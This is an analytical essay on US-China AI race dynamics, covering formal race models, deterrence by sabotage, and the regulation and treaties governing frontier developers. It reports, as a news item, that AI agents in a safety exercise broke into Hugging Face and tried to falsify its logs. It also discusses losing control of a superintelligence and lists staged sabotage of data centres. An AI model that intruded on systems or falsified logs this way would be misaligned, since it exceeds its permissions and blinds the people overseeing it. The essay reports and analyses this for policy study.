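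If all the US government's accusations are correct, six more Chinese developers have military ties: Alibaba, Baidu, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, DeepSeek, Tencent and Zhipu. China would then have eight, compared with six in the United States. These totals come from hand-picked lists, so they don't measure either country's share of the field. But on these totals, American officials can't consistently treat the accusations as proof of military ties and also accept that military-linked AGI work is concentrated in the United States.

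## What the concentration implies for a race

Six of the nine prominent developers with documented military ties are American. The effect on safety depends on how the developers and governments that are behind respond. Fitzgerald and colleagues drew on a model of an AI race from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In that model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

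### How the model works

Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, or how much it dislikes the rival's success compared with its own. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model doesn't cover enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, as in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that officials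 in an AI race could reason the same way.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. It has two options:

- If it undercuts the leader, it wins, and its AI succeeds with a probability of about *s* − *D*. That is also its expected payoff.
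- If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which the second team values at *s*(1 − *e*).

The second team has no reason to undercut as long as *s* − *D* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is larger than 1. This is the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give. With a lead of 0.2, it produces these results:

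| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, a leader that raised its safety to 0.6 would lose, because the second team could win with safety just under 0.4 and get a payoff of about 0.4, compared with only 0.3 if it let the leader win.

Nobody can measure a real developer's lead or enmity on these scales. The percentages show how the factors interact and are not estimates of the actual risk.

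### More teams and more information

Adding teams tends to shrink the lead. If the capabilities of *n* teams are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, they divide that range into *n* + 1 gaps of the same average length. The average lead of the top team over the second is therefore 1/(*n* + 1), or a third with two teams and a sixth with five.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. The table applies their formulas to capabilities between 0 and 1.

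| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0% | 44% | 19% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0% | 54% | 39% |

The risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A small cut in safety then only slightly improves a team's chance of winning. If a team knows it is just behind the leader, it knows a small cut would put it ahead, so the leader has to cut its own safety too. When teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones take risks to compensate.

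The rows with lower enmity show that knowing everyone's capability can still be safer than knowing only one's own, because a leader that knows it is far ahead can be careful and still win.

The risk also depends on how much a team gains by skimping on precautions. In the table, the weakest possible team could tie with the strongest by dropping all its precautions while the strongest kept all of its own. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 4 instead, the risk with two fully hostile and fully informed teams would fall from 67 to 23 per cent. With this wider range, adding teams can even lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability. At an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent, because weak teams, which are the ones that take risks, are less likely to win.

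### Applying the model to the counts

The model greatly overstates the competition if all 72 projects of 2020 are counted as being in the race. It would put the average lead at 1/73 and, at full enmity, the chance of disaster at 99 per cent. The model assumes that capability is spread evenly, and Fitzgerald and colleagues recorded project sizes partly to see whether that was realistic. If size is any guide to capability, it wasn't, since 30 projects were small and only four were large.

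With just the four large projects, the average lead would be 0.2. The average risk would be 80 per cent at an enmity of 1, 61 per cent at 0.5 and 33 per cent at 0.2. A fixed lead of 0.2 gave zero risk at an enmity of 0.2, but a lead that averages 0.2 is often smaller, so some risk remains. Even four projects may be too many for 2020, because two of them were brain simulations, but four is probably too few for 2026.

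The model doesn't include each country's share of the projects, but that share could affect enmity. An American company may prefer another American company's success to a Chinese company's, and one government can make rules for all the companies in its territory. If so, concentration in one country should reduce the risk among the companies there.

Military ties could have the opposite effect across borders. The second team decides whether to undercut the leader on safety, and its choice depends on how much it dislikes the leader's success. An American leader's work for the Pentagon could therefore reduce safety, even if the leader's own attitude stayed the same, by making a Chinese rival or the Chinese government more afraid of what American success would bring.

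Armstrong and colleagues gave all teams the same enmity and left different levels as a possible refinement, but their argument extends easily to that case. The leader's safety can be no higher than the smallest value of *D*/*e* among its rivals. Suppose an American leader is 0.1 ahead of an American rival with an enmity of 0.2, and 0.3 ahead of a Chinese rival with an enmity of 0.5. The American rival limits the leader's safety to 0.5 and the Chinese rival limits it to 0.6, so the leader chooses 0.5. If military ties then raise the Chinese rival's enmity to 1, the leader's safety drops to 0.3. The chance of disaster rises from 50 to 70 per cent, although the lead and enmity between the American companies have not changed.

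Concentration of AGI research in one country can make domestic competition less intense but still raise the overall risk if the main rival becomes a more distant but more hostile one.

### The optimistic reading and the security dilemma

Fitzgerald and colleagues thought a risky race might be avoidable. They argued that the concentration of projects in the United States and allied countries would make informal coordination and formal policy easier. Many projects also shared the aim of benefiting humanity, which might make them less eager to beat each other. They also cited governments' apparent lack of interest in AGI, the projects that China and the United States shared, and the links between projects, such as joint safety research by DeepMind and OpenAI.

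They had some doubts about this themselves. The projects they added in 2020 had fewer links with one another than the earlier ones, and more of them kept their code private, which could indicate a more competitive field. They also noted that projects with humanitarian goals might disagree about what would benefit humanity.

The opposing argument comes from international relations theory. In a security dilemma, a state that arms to protect itself makes its neighbours less safe. They arm in response, which seems to confirm the first state's fears. This can happen even if neither side wants war. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply this kind of reasoning to superintelligence, assuming that states care above all about survival. If one state expects another's AI to overwhelm its defences, the other's peaceful intentions offer little reassurance, because intentions can change.

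General-purpose AI makes the problem worse because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. The Pentagon buys Google's models for routine office work and for classified networks. A Chinese official who sees only the contracts can't tell how much of the work is routine, and an American official has the same difficulty with Chinese companies that deal with the industry ministry. If each side assumes the worst, even modest military ties will increase hostility.

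### What has happened since 2020

Relations between the United States and China have mostly gone against the optimistic reading. The US government has restricted exports of advanced chips and put several Chinese AI developers on security blacklists. The essay *Please don't win the AI race* quotes President Trump declaring that America started the AI race and is going to win it. The two governments have also held talks about AI.

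Humanitarian goals haven't prevented this either. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has argued that democracies should lead in AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, whom Katzke and Futerman quote, has called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to "achieve robust military superiority". Both men presumably think democratic leadership in AI would benefit humanity, but a Chinese reader could reasonably take their statements as a threat.

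The evidence on competition within the United States is mixed. Google has merged its two main laboratories, which removes one competitor, but other companies have entered the field. American developers have signed joint safety commitments, but when the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over its terms in February 2026, OpenAI reportedly completed its own agreement the same day. This looks like undercutting, although the terms concerned military use of a finished model and OpenAI says it kept similar limits. Sharing a government did not soften the competition here, because the companies were competing for that government's business.

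Recent events fit the security dilemma better, but it is hard to show that one side's actions caused the other's. The Pentagon has sought downloadable American models partly in response to Chinese ones, though both militaries would probably have bought useful software whatever the other did.

Both are also mainly buying applications, which is evidence of competition in military AI but only indirect evidence of a race between states to build AGI.

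### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, openly proposed such a race. The first of 32 recommendations in its annual report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as the government-technology news site MeriTalk reported. The commission's definition of AGI is much more demanding than GCRI's. It requires systems to match or exceed human abilities in all cognitive domains and says they would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

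The original Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The commission's version would have relied on companies, with multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre firms. The commission also wanted the Defense Department to give the project's supplies its highest priority rating. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised Palantir's chief executive, told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power.

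Supporters of a race argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, so the United States can't risk letting China build it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the advantage to that of nuclear weapons. Supporters also think that a race is inevitable and that trying to cooperate with China could be dangerously naive. The concentration of developers and chips in the United States strengthens their case because it gives the country a good chance of winning.

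The evidence that China was running such a race was thin. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commission's description of the two countries as "neck and neck", but that description covered critical and emerging technologies in general and doesn't show that China had a state programme to build AGI. The Chinese state supports the field and Chinese companies name AGI as a goal, but American companies also name it as a goal without a Manhattan Project.

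Hendrycks and colleagues object that a project like this would provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. They imagine a desert compound easily visible to satellites, with many Chinese nationals on its staff because many of the field's best researchers are Chinese. They argue that China would not wait for the United States to finish the project and dictate terms to it. For the project to end in American dominance, it would have to escape sabotage, outpace China, keep control of an AI that was improving itself, and turn the result into a superior weapon. They expect most other paths to lead to a dangerous escalation or worse.

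The commission did not ask for a single compound in the desert. A programme spread across several companies would be harder to destroy in one attack, but also harder to keep secret and protect from spies. The objection to the stated purpose remains, since a rival will worry about a programme "dedicated to racing" wherever its computers are.

There is no public sign that Congress has funded such a programme. In November 2025 Trump compared a different programme, the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, to the Manhattan Project. The mission's stated aim is to speed up scientific research with AI, not to build AGI, but the Chinese government may have taken the comparison to mean otherwise.

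### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter each other instead. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers and the US military. They argue that a state close to a monopoly on superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival whether or not it kept control of the system, so rivals would disable the project before it was finished. Each state, expecting this, should hold back. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which a first strike would bring ruinous retaliation.

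"Superintelligence Strategy" gives priority to deterring an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. Its example is one AI that does research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. A small lead could then grow too quickly for anyone to catch up or to check that the new systems were safe.

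A state could respond in stages:

1. Spy on the developer's staff, devices and offices.
2. Secretly damage training, for example by corrupting data or making chips fail more often.
3. Attack data centres or their power plants openly with cyberweapons.
4. Attack them physically.
5. Threaten other assets or widen the conflict.

Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already in this position because data centres are so hard to protect. Building one underground could take three to five times as long as usual and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still reach it. They want states to keep the stand-off stable by saying clearly how they would respond at each stage, not fortifying their data centres and allowing inspections. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, though SpaceX's Colossus 2 is in Memphis.

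*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to several objections to deterrence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive lead, because the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming advantage. This may be true, but the case for deterrence then depends on a kind of progress that nobody has yet seen.

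Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, and Jason Ross Arnold, worry that poor information could lead a state to attack too early because it misjudged how close a rival was, or too late because a breakthrough was hard to see. Hendrycks and Khoja accept both dangers but say that they come from racing towards superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. They add that inspections and agreed responses would reduce these dangers. That is fair about inspections, but a public policy of sabotage could also make governments more willing to carry it out.

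Rehman and colleagues also question whether the threat would deter anyone, as does David Abecassis. If the penalty for racing is that the project fails, a state that gets caught ends up roughly where it would have been if it had never started, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a racing state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would reveal its intentions, and that others could then go further. This answer relies on consequences beyond the loss of the project, and the more the deterrent depends on them, the harder it is to separate from a threat of war.

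Abecassis adds that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections are for months or years, and that states could agree on earlier limits. They don't think the limits have to be precise. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would lead to a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the threshold. They also reject comparisons with nuclear retaliation, because sabotage is meant to stop a project before it succeeds and can work even if nobody knows who did it.

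Another critic argues, in *The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong*, that the threats do not settle into a Nash equilibrium, where no side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. If so, the uncertainty would lead to miscalculation. Whether there is an equilibrium depends on how much each side loses from sabotage and how reliably it can detect a project, and neither is known.

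The concentration of AI in the United States makes deterrence uneven. With most of the world's AI computing capacity, the United States has the most to lose from sabotage and is also the country most likely to provoke it. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spare data centres that only run consumer services, but the same company may serve consumers, train its next model and supply the Pentagon. Because of these military ties, an attack meant to stop a training run could look like the start of a war.

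### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman argue against the race without relying on threats. They accept two assumptions its supporters need: that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They argue that these same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

The first danger they describe is war. If an American project could make China's nuclear deterrent useless, China might attack before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberweapons or conventional missiles in the hope of keeping the conflict limited. Keeping the project secret would give China more reason to attack, but if China could spy on it, it could steal the results and keep up. China might hold back if it expected to win the race itself, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

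The second danger is losing control of the system. A technology that could defeat every army could also threaten the state that made it. A lasting advantage would require very rapid progress, since slower progress would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. But rapid progress would also leave less time to develop ways of controlling the system.

The third risk is to democracy inside the winning country. If the United States won, the few people in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country, which would make a coup much easier. An American superintelligence built quickly and in secret could end the democracy that supporters of a race want to protect from a Chinese one.

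Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if it expects the other to do so. They illustrate it with made-up payoffs, which for one of the states are as follows:

| | Other state holds back | Other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

Racing is better here only if the other state races too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would be better whatever the other state did. If the other state holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better if *p* is more than 1/9, or about 11 per cent. On these numbers, a state would need only weak evidence that its rival was complying, which is why they think imperfect verification would be enough.

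The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. A government that valued this outcome at 9 would need to be at least 50 per cent confident that its rival was holding back before holding back itself. If it valued the outcome above 10, it would race whatever its rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Supporters and opponents of a race disagree mostly about this number. Someone who thinks that the United States could win without a war, keep control of the system and remain a democracy will set it high.

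Even a government that takes the dangers seriously might race if it expects China to. Katzke and Futerman suppose that an American superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of getting out of control. If the United States holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China builds one, which the United States considers as bad as losing control of its own. A government that cares only about its own survival would go ahead. An agreement would change its mind only if it brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 per cent.

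They think such an agreement is feasible because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not yet be part of the economy. Research on arms control suggests that inspections work best under these conditions, because inspectors can check what they need to without seeing much else. Military ties have weakened this argument. The companies with the largest training runs also sell general models to the public and the Pentagon, so frontier AI is neither clearly separate from civilian AI nor outside the economy. Inspectors might still be able to monitor the largest training runs if they could do so without learning about military work.

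Hendrycks and colleagues are more pessimistic about voluntary restraint. They expect states to break their promises unless threatened with force, since armed forces want many of the capabilities that a moratorium would ban. Katzke and Futerman reply that states which understand the dangers would have little reason to cheat, and that the prospect of conflict may be enough to enforce a moratorium. Both sides expect fear of war to keep states from racing, and they differ mainly on whether governments should prepare the sabotage and announce it in advance.

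*Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) compares the race to superintelligence with the nuclear arms race. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years. The arms race that followed brought it closer to destruction than ever before, and President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. The comparison supports Katzke and Futerman's warning about races. It also counts against an assumption they share with their opponents, that being first brings lasting dominance, because it did not do so for the United States.

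### What the race model leaves out

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the first team to finish wins and the race ends. So far, however, several companies have sold frontier models at the same time and made money from them. A developer that expects to do well financially in second place has less reason to take risks to finish first. Recursive self-improvement could change this by putting one developer far ahead.

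Progress has also come in steps, with a new AI system every few months. Developers can learn from a failure and fix it before the next release. The race model doesn't allow this, because its single winner either succeeds or causes a disaster. But frequent releases give developers many more chances to cut corners. Precautions don't always slow a company down, since customers pay for reliable products. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the race model, a reader suggested that teams would need some safety to be effective in the real world, and proposed adding a government regulator.

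In the model, espionage would make disaster more likely. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4. If a rival steals enough of its work to reduce the lead to 0.05, the safety level falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 90 per cent. A leader that notices the theft might also become more hostile. Better security would protect the lead but make it harder for other states to see that a project was harmless.

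In the model, more information about how capable each team is usually increases the risk. Inspections could instead show whether a state was keeping to an agreement, which makes restraint easier in a trust dilemma. A badly designed inspection might reveal capability as well as compliance.

The model does not include governments, although they are now customers of most of the leading American developers. A government could make the race safer by paying for careful testing, or more dangerous by rewarding whoever delivers first. The Pentagon buys from several companies to avoid depending on one, which may also keep more of them near the front of the race. In most versions of the model, that raises the risk.

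## What the concentration implies for regulation and treaties

Governments can also make a race safer by regulating developers, and GCRI's surveys argued that the concentration of AGI projects would help them do so. Baum found in 2017 that the only projects entirely outside the United States and its allies were in China or Russia, and that all of these had strong academic or Western ties. In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues thought that the United States and its allies could set policy covering most projects, including all the larger ones. They expected governments mainly to regulate private research rather than drive it.

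In 2020, regulating the four largest projects would have required the American, British and Swiss governments. Now that the Swiss projects have closed and DeepMind has merged with Google Brain, the American government alone has authority over much more of the frontier. But Chinese developers have grown too, and no agreement among American allies would bind them, so the part of the argument about "all the larger ones" no longer holds.

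The argument also concerns only jurisdiction, the legal power to make rules. A government may have that power and prefer not to use it.

### How the United States has used its jurisdiction

The first American laws on frontier developers came from states. California enacted its law in September 2025. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours. Neither state requires developers to get permission before releasing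 a model.

The federal government has mostly tried to limit state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ten-year moratorium on them, but in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law the same year, although the industry had asked for a veto.

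Utah came close to passing its own frontier AI law. Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from developers above the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and a House committee approved it without dissent. In February the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, and the bill died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia has since won a seat in that Senate and plans to bring the bill back (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

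Industry groups want one national standard. Matt Schruers, who leads a trade association for technology companies, told the panel Keith covered that differing state rules burden small businesses most. That complaint is reasonable for AI law in general but weak for frontier laws, because small businesses don't train models with 10²⁶ operations.

Congress has passed no comprehensive law. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, uses the same threshold and originally barred states from adding their own requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The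 bill's Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

November's elections improved the bill's chances. From January the Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will still be short of the 60 Senate votes normally needed to end debate, and far short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto. A federal law therefore needs Republican votes and, in practice, Trump's consent.

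### The White House accord

Trump prefers what he calls "self-policing". On 29 September 2026 he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is one page long. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its four layers:

1. Controls during training and deployment that check models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and stop them from getting into other systems.
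2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems.
3. An outside auditor.
4. An independent committee of the board that reads the audits and enforces repairs.

The accord's design is sensible for a company that wants to control itself, but it has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". Three of the six American developers on the earlier roster (Microsoft, Reflection and Safe Superintelligence) did not sign.

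Since October, the White House has announced dates for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They would adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will learn little about its safety unless the audits, or at least their main findings, become public.

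The accord followed two other voluntary efforts. In June Trump ordered a scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In August officials met the leading companies to clear up confusion about the rules for such models, but they did not publish the rules, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Smaller developers that have not seen the rules will find them hard to follow.

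Existing law gives the government some power over AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several of them for possible unfair or deceptive practices. A new Super Intelligence Force is considering how liability law applies to them and is due to report around the start of February. But the harshest known federal action against an American AGI developer in 2026 came from the Pentagon, which designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and complained that the company restricted its model too much.

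### Europe's reach over foreign developers

The European Union, by contrast, has few frontier developers but a binding law. Its AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks it finds, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

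This gives the EU influence over both OpenAI and Alibaba, as long as they want European customers. A developer could avoid the rules by staying out of the market, and the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release. That exemption is a serious gap because dangerous behaviour can occur during testing. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes how nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to falsify its logs. Only the government where a developer works is well placed to supervise what happens before release, and for most of the largest developers that is the United States.

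### How military ties weaken civilian rules

Article 2(3) of the AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public body or a private company. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a human rights treaty that opened for signature in 2024, goes further by excluding national defence altogether and not requiring governments to apply it to activities that protect their national security. California's law has a narrower exception, since its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

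These exemptions were easier to apply when military and civilian systems were different products. An American developer could now train one model and offer two versions, a general one used by European hospitals and another used by a European army and adapted to refuse fewer requests.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models cover the model the hospitals use. According to the Act's preamble, a system sold for both civilian and military purposes stays within the rules, so the developer can't avoid them by also selling to a military customer. The army would also learn something about its own version from tests of the shared model.

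The army's version is exempt from the Act if its only use is military. European regulators would have no power to test how it behaves when it refuses fewer requests. The developer probably wouldn't have to report an accident in military use, even one caused by a fault that the hospitals' version shares. If the army lent its version to the police, the Act would apply again. If the same developer built a third version only for the Pentagon and never offered it in Europe, the Act would not apply.

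Military ties therefore weaken civilian rules most where the military version of a model differs from the civilian one. The rules would have considerable effect when a military uses the ordinary product, and much less when it orders major changes, as the Pentagon's 2025 prototype agreements allow. None of these rules would cover a model trained from the start for a classified programme, however dangerous its general abilities were.

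### The government as regulator and customer

Four of the accord's six signatories (Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI's parent, SpaceX) also agreed in May to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. The administration thus asks these companies to be careful but also wants their newest models quickly. It might overlook a safety problem in a model the armed forces depend on. It might also use its powers to punish a supplier that criticises it, as one of the two courts in the Anthropic dispute found it had done.

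The United States has faced this conflict of interest before. After the Second World War, the Atomic Energy Commission made nuclear weapons material, promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics thought the first two jobs made it a lenient regulator, and in 1974 Congress moved regulation to a separate agency.

Still, there is a good case for military involvement. Armed forces know how to protect secrets from foreign spies, which matters if a stolen model could save a rival years of research. They can require tests in their contracts even when no law does. Elected officials control the armed forces, whereas a company's managers answer mainly to its owners, so someone who fears a private monopoly over AGI could reasonably want the state closely involved.

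Each of these benefits depends on how the state behaves. Secrecy keeps out independent researchers as well as spies. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office is separate from the officials who buy the weapons, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half in 2025. Legislators can oversee classified work only if the executive tells them about it, and the public sees little of it. Military involvement would be safer with a civilian regulator that buys nothing from the developers and has staff cleared to examine the military versions, but none of the American measures described here would create one.

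### What remains of the surveys' remedies

The surveys proposed different remedies for different institutions. For universities, they adopted Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox's 2013 proposal for boards that would review risky AI projects as ethics committees review medical studies. Fitzgerald and colleagues expected these boards to matter less as academic projects declined. Companies now build nearly all the most capable systems, which university boards would not review.

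The accord keeps the principle that someone other than the researchers should review the work, and gives that job to auditors and board committees. But while a university board can stop a study, the accord gives no outsider the power to stop a training run.

The move from universities to companies may not have made developers less careful. Fitzgerald and colleagues found at least moderate engagement with safety at 19 of the 42 purely corporate projects, compared with 5 of the 13 purely academic ones. The difference is small, and they counted only what projects said in public, where a company has more reason than a professor to advertise its concern.

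For companies, the surveys recommended focusing on financial incentives and corporate governance, including action by employees. This has held up better than their other advice. Employee protest looks weaker since Google signed its agreement for classified work, but legal protection for whistleblowers doesn't depend on management's consent. A trade association's campaign against state laws fits the surveys' warning that companies would resist restrictions if AGI research became profitable.

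Open code was the hardest problem in 2020, and it still is. Fitzgerald and colleagues thought open code complicated the political geography of AGI because people anywhere could continue the work. Most of the source code that projects published then would have been of little use without the team's expertise. A finished model that anyone can download is far more useful. Rules for downloadable models have to work before publication, when a government can still require tests. After release, a government can't recall the model, and users can remove many of its safeguards.

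The surveys' most successful suggestion was to concentrate on the larger projects. California, the EU and the FRONTIER Act all use training compute to decide which developers to cover. Compute thresholds exempt the hobbyists who made up much of the 2020 list, though legislators will have to revise the thresholds as training gets cheaper.

### Four kinds of international agreement

No single government has jurisdiction over both the American and the Chinese developers. The table compares four ways to cover more of the field.

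| Option | Who must join | What members could verify | How a classified programme could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-led agreement among allies | The United States, the United Kingdom and the main suppliers of chips and chipmaking tools | Audits, incident reports, chip sales and locations | Through a defence exemption, since allies rarely inspect each other's secret work |
| US-China agreement | Both governments | Incidents each side reports; with inspections, the largest data centres | By using undeclared computers or military sites closed to inspectors |
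| Joint international project | At least the United States and China | Work inside the shared laboratory | By copying its results into a secret national project |
| Wider treaty | Every country able to host very large training runs | Declarations, chip registers and inspections | Through a defence exemption or a hidden site |

An agreement among allies is closest to what GCRI had in mind, and the concentration of developers makes it the easiest of the four to set up. The allies have so far cooperated more on supply than on safety. The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its signatories to economic security and treats reliable supply chains as indispensable to it. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's foreign ministry, seeks to promote entrepreneurship and innovation.

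The United States has not consistently applied its export controls, the strictest rules it has asked other countries to accept. Records released in November show that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers by May, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Lau and colleagues. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by then, but an ally that had turned away Chinese customers at Washington's request would still have reason to feel misled.

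In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, a joint project between countries that would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI systems. This would end the race to build them if every country complied. The United States made a similar offer for nuclear technology in 1946, but it would have kept its own bombs until international controls were in place, and the Soviet Union refused. A country with most of the world's AI computing capacity would be in the same position as the United States was. It would want to see the controls working before it gave up its lead, while other countries would want it to give up its lead first.

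Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, drafted a wider treaty in 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of all but small clusters of AI chips. Today's frontier models exceed that limit, so companies would have to give up a large and profitable business. Concentration would help inspectors, who could start with a few companies and a few dozen large sites. Nvidia has also announced that some overseas cloud providers will have to verify where its chips are.

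Older treaties leave some military work unchecked. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections but may withdraw material from them to fuel naval reactors. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. A defence exemption like the ones in European AI law would be a much more serious gap in an AGI treaty, because the dangerous system might be the exempt one.

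The current American government doesn't want a wider treaty. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

### The US-China dialogue

The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk. In 2024 Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little followed until May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI (TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). At their September summit in Washington they added a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and planned the next round of talks for November.

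The White House calls these talks the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. Trump has ordered the executive branch to use "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name doesn't mean the talks cover only superintelligence. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording (Mint's *US-China AI hotline*) but still calls the technology AI.

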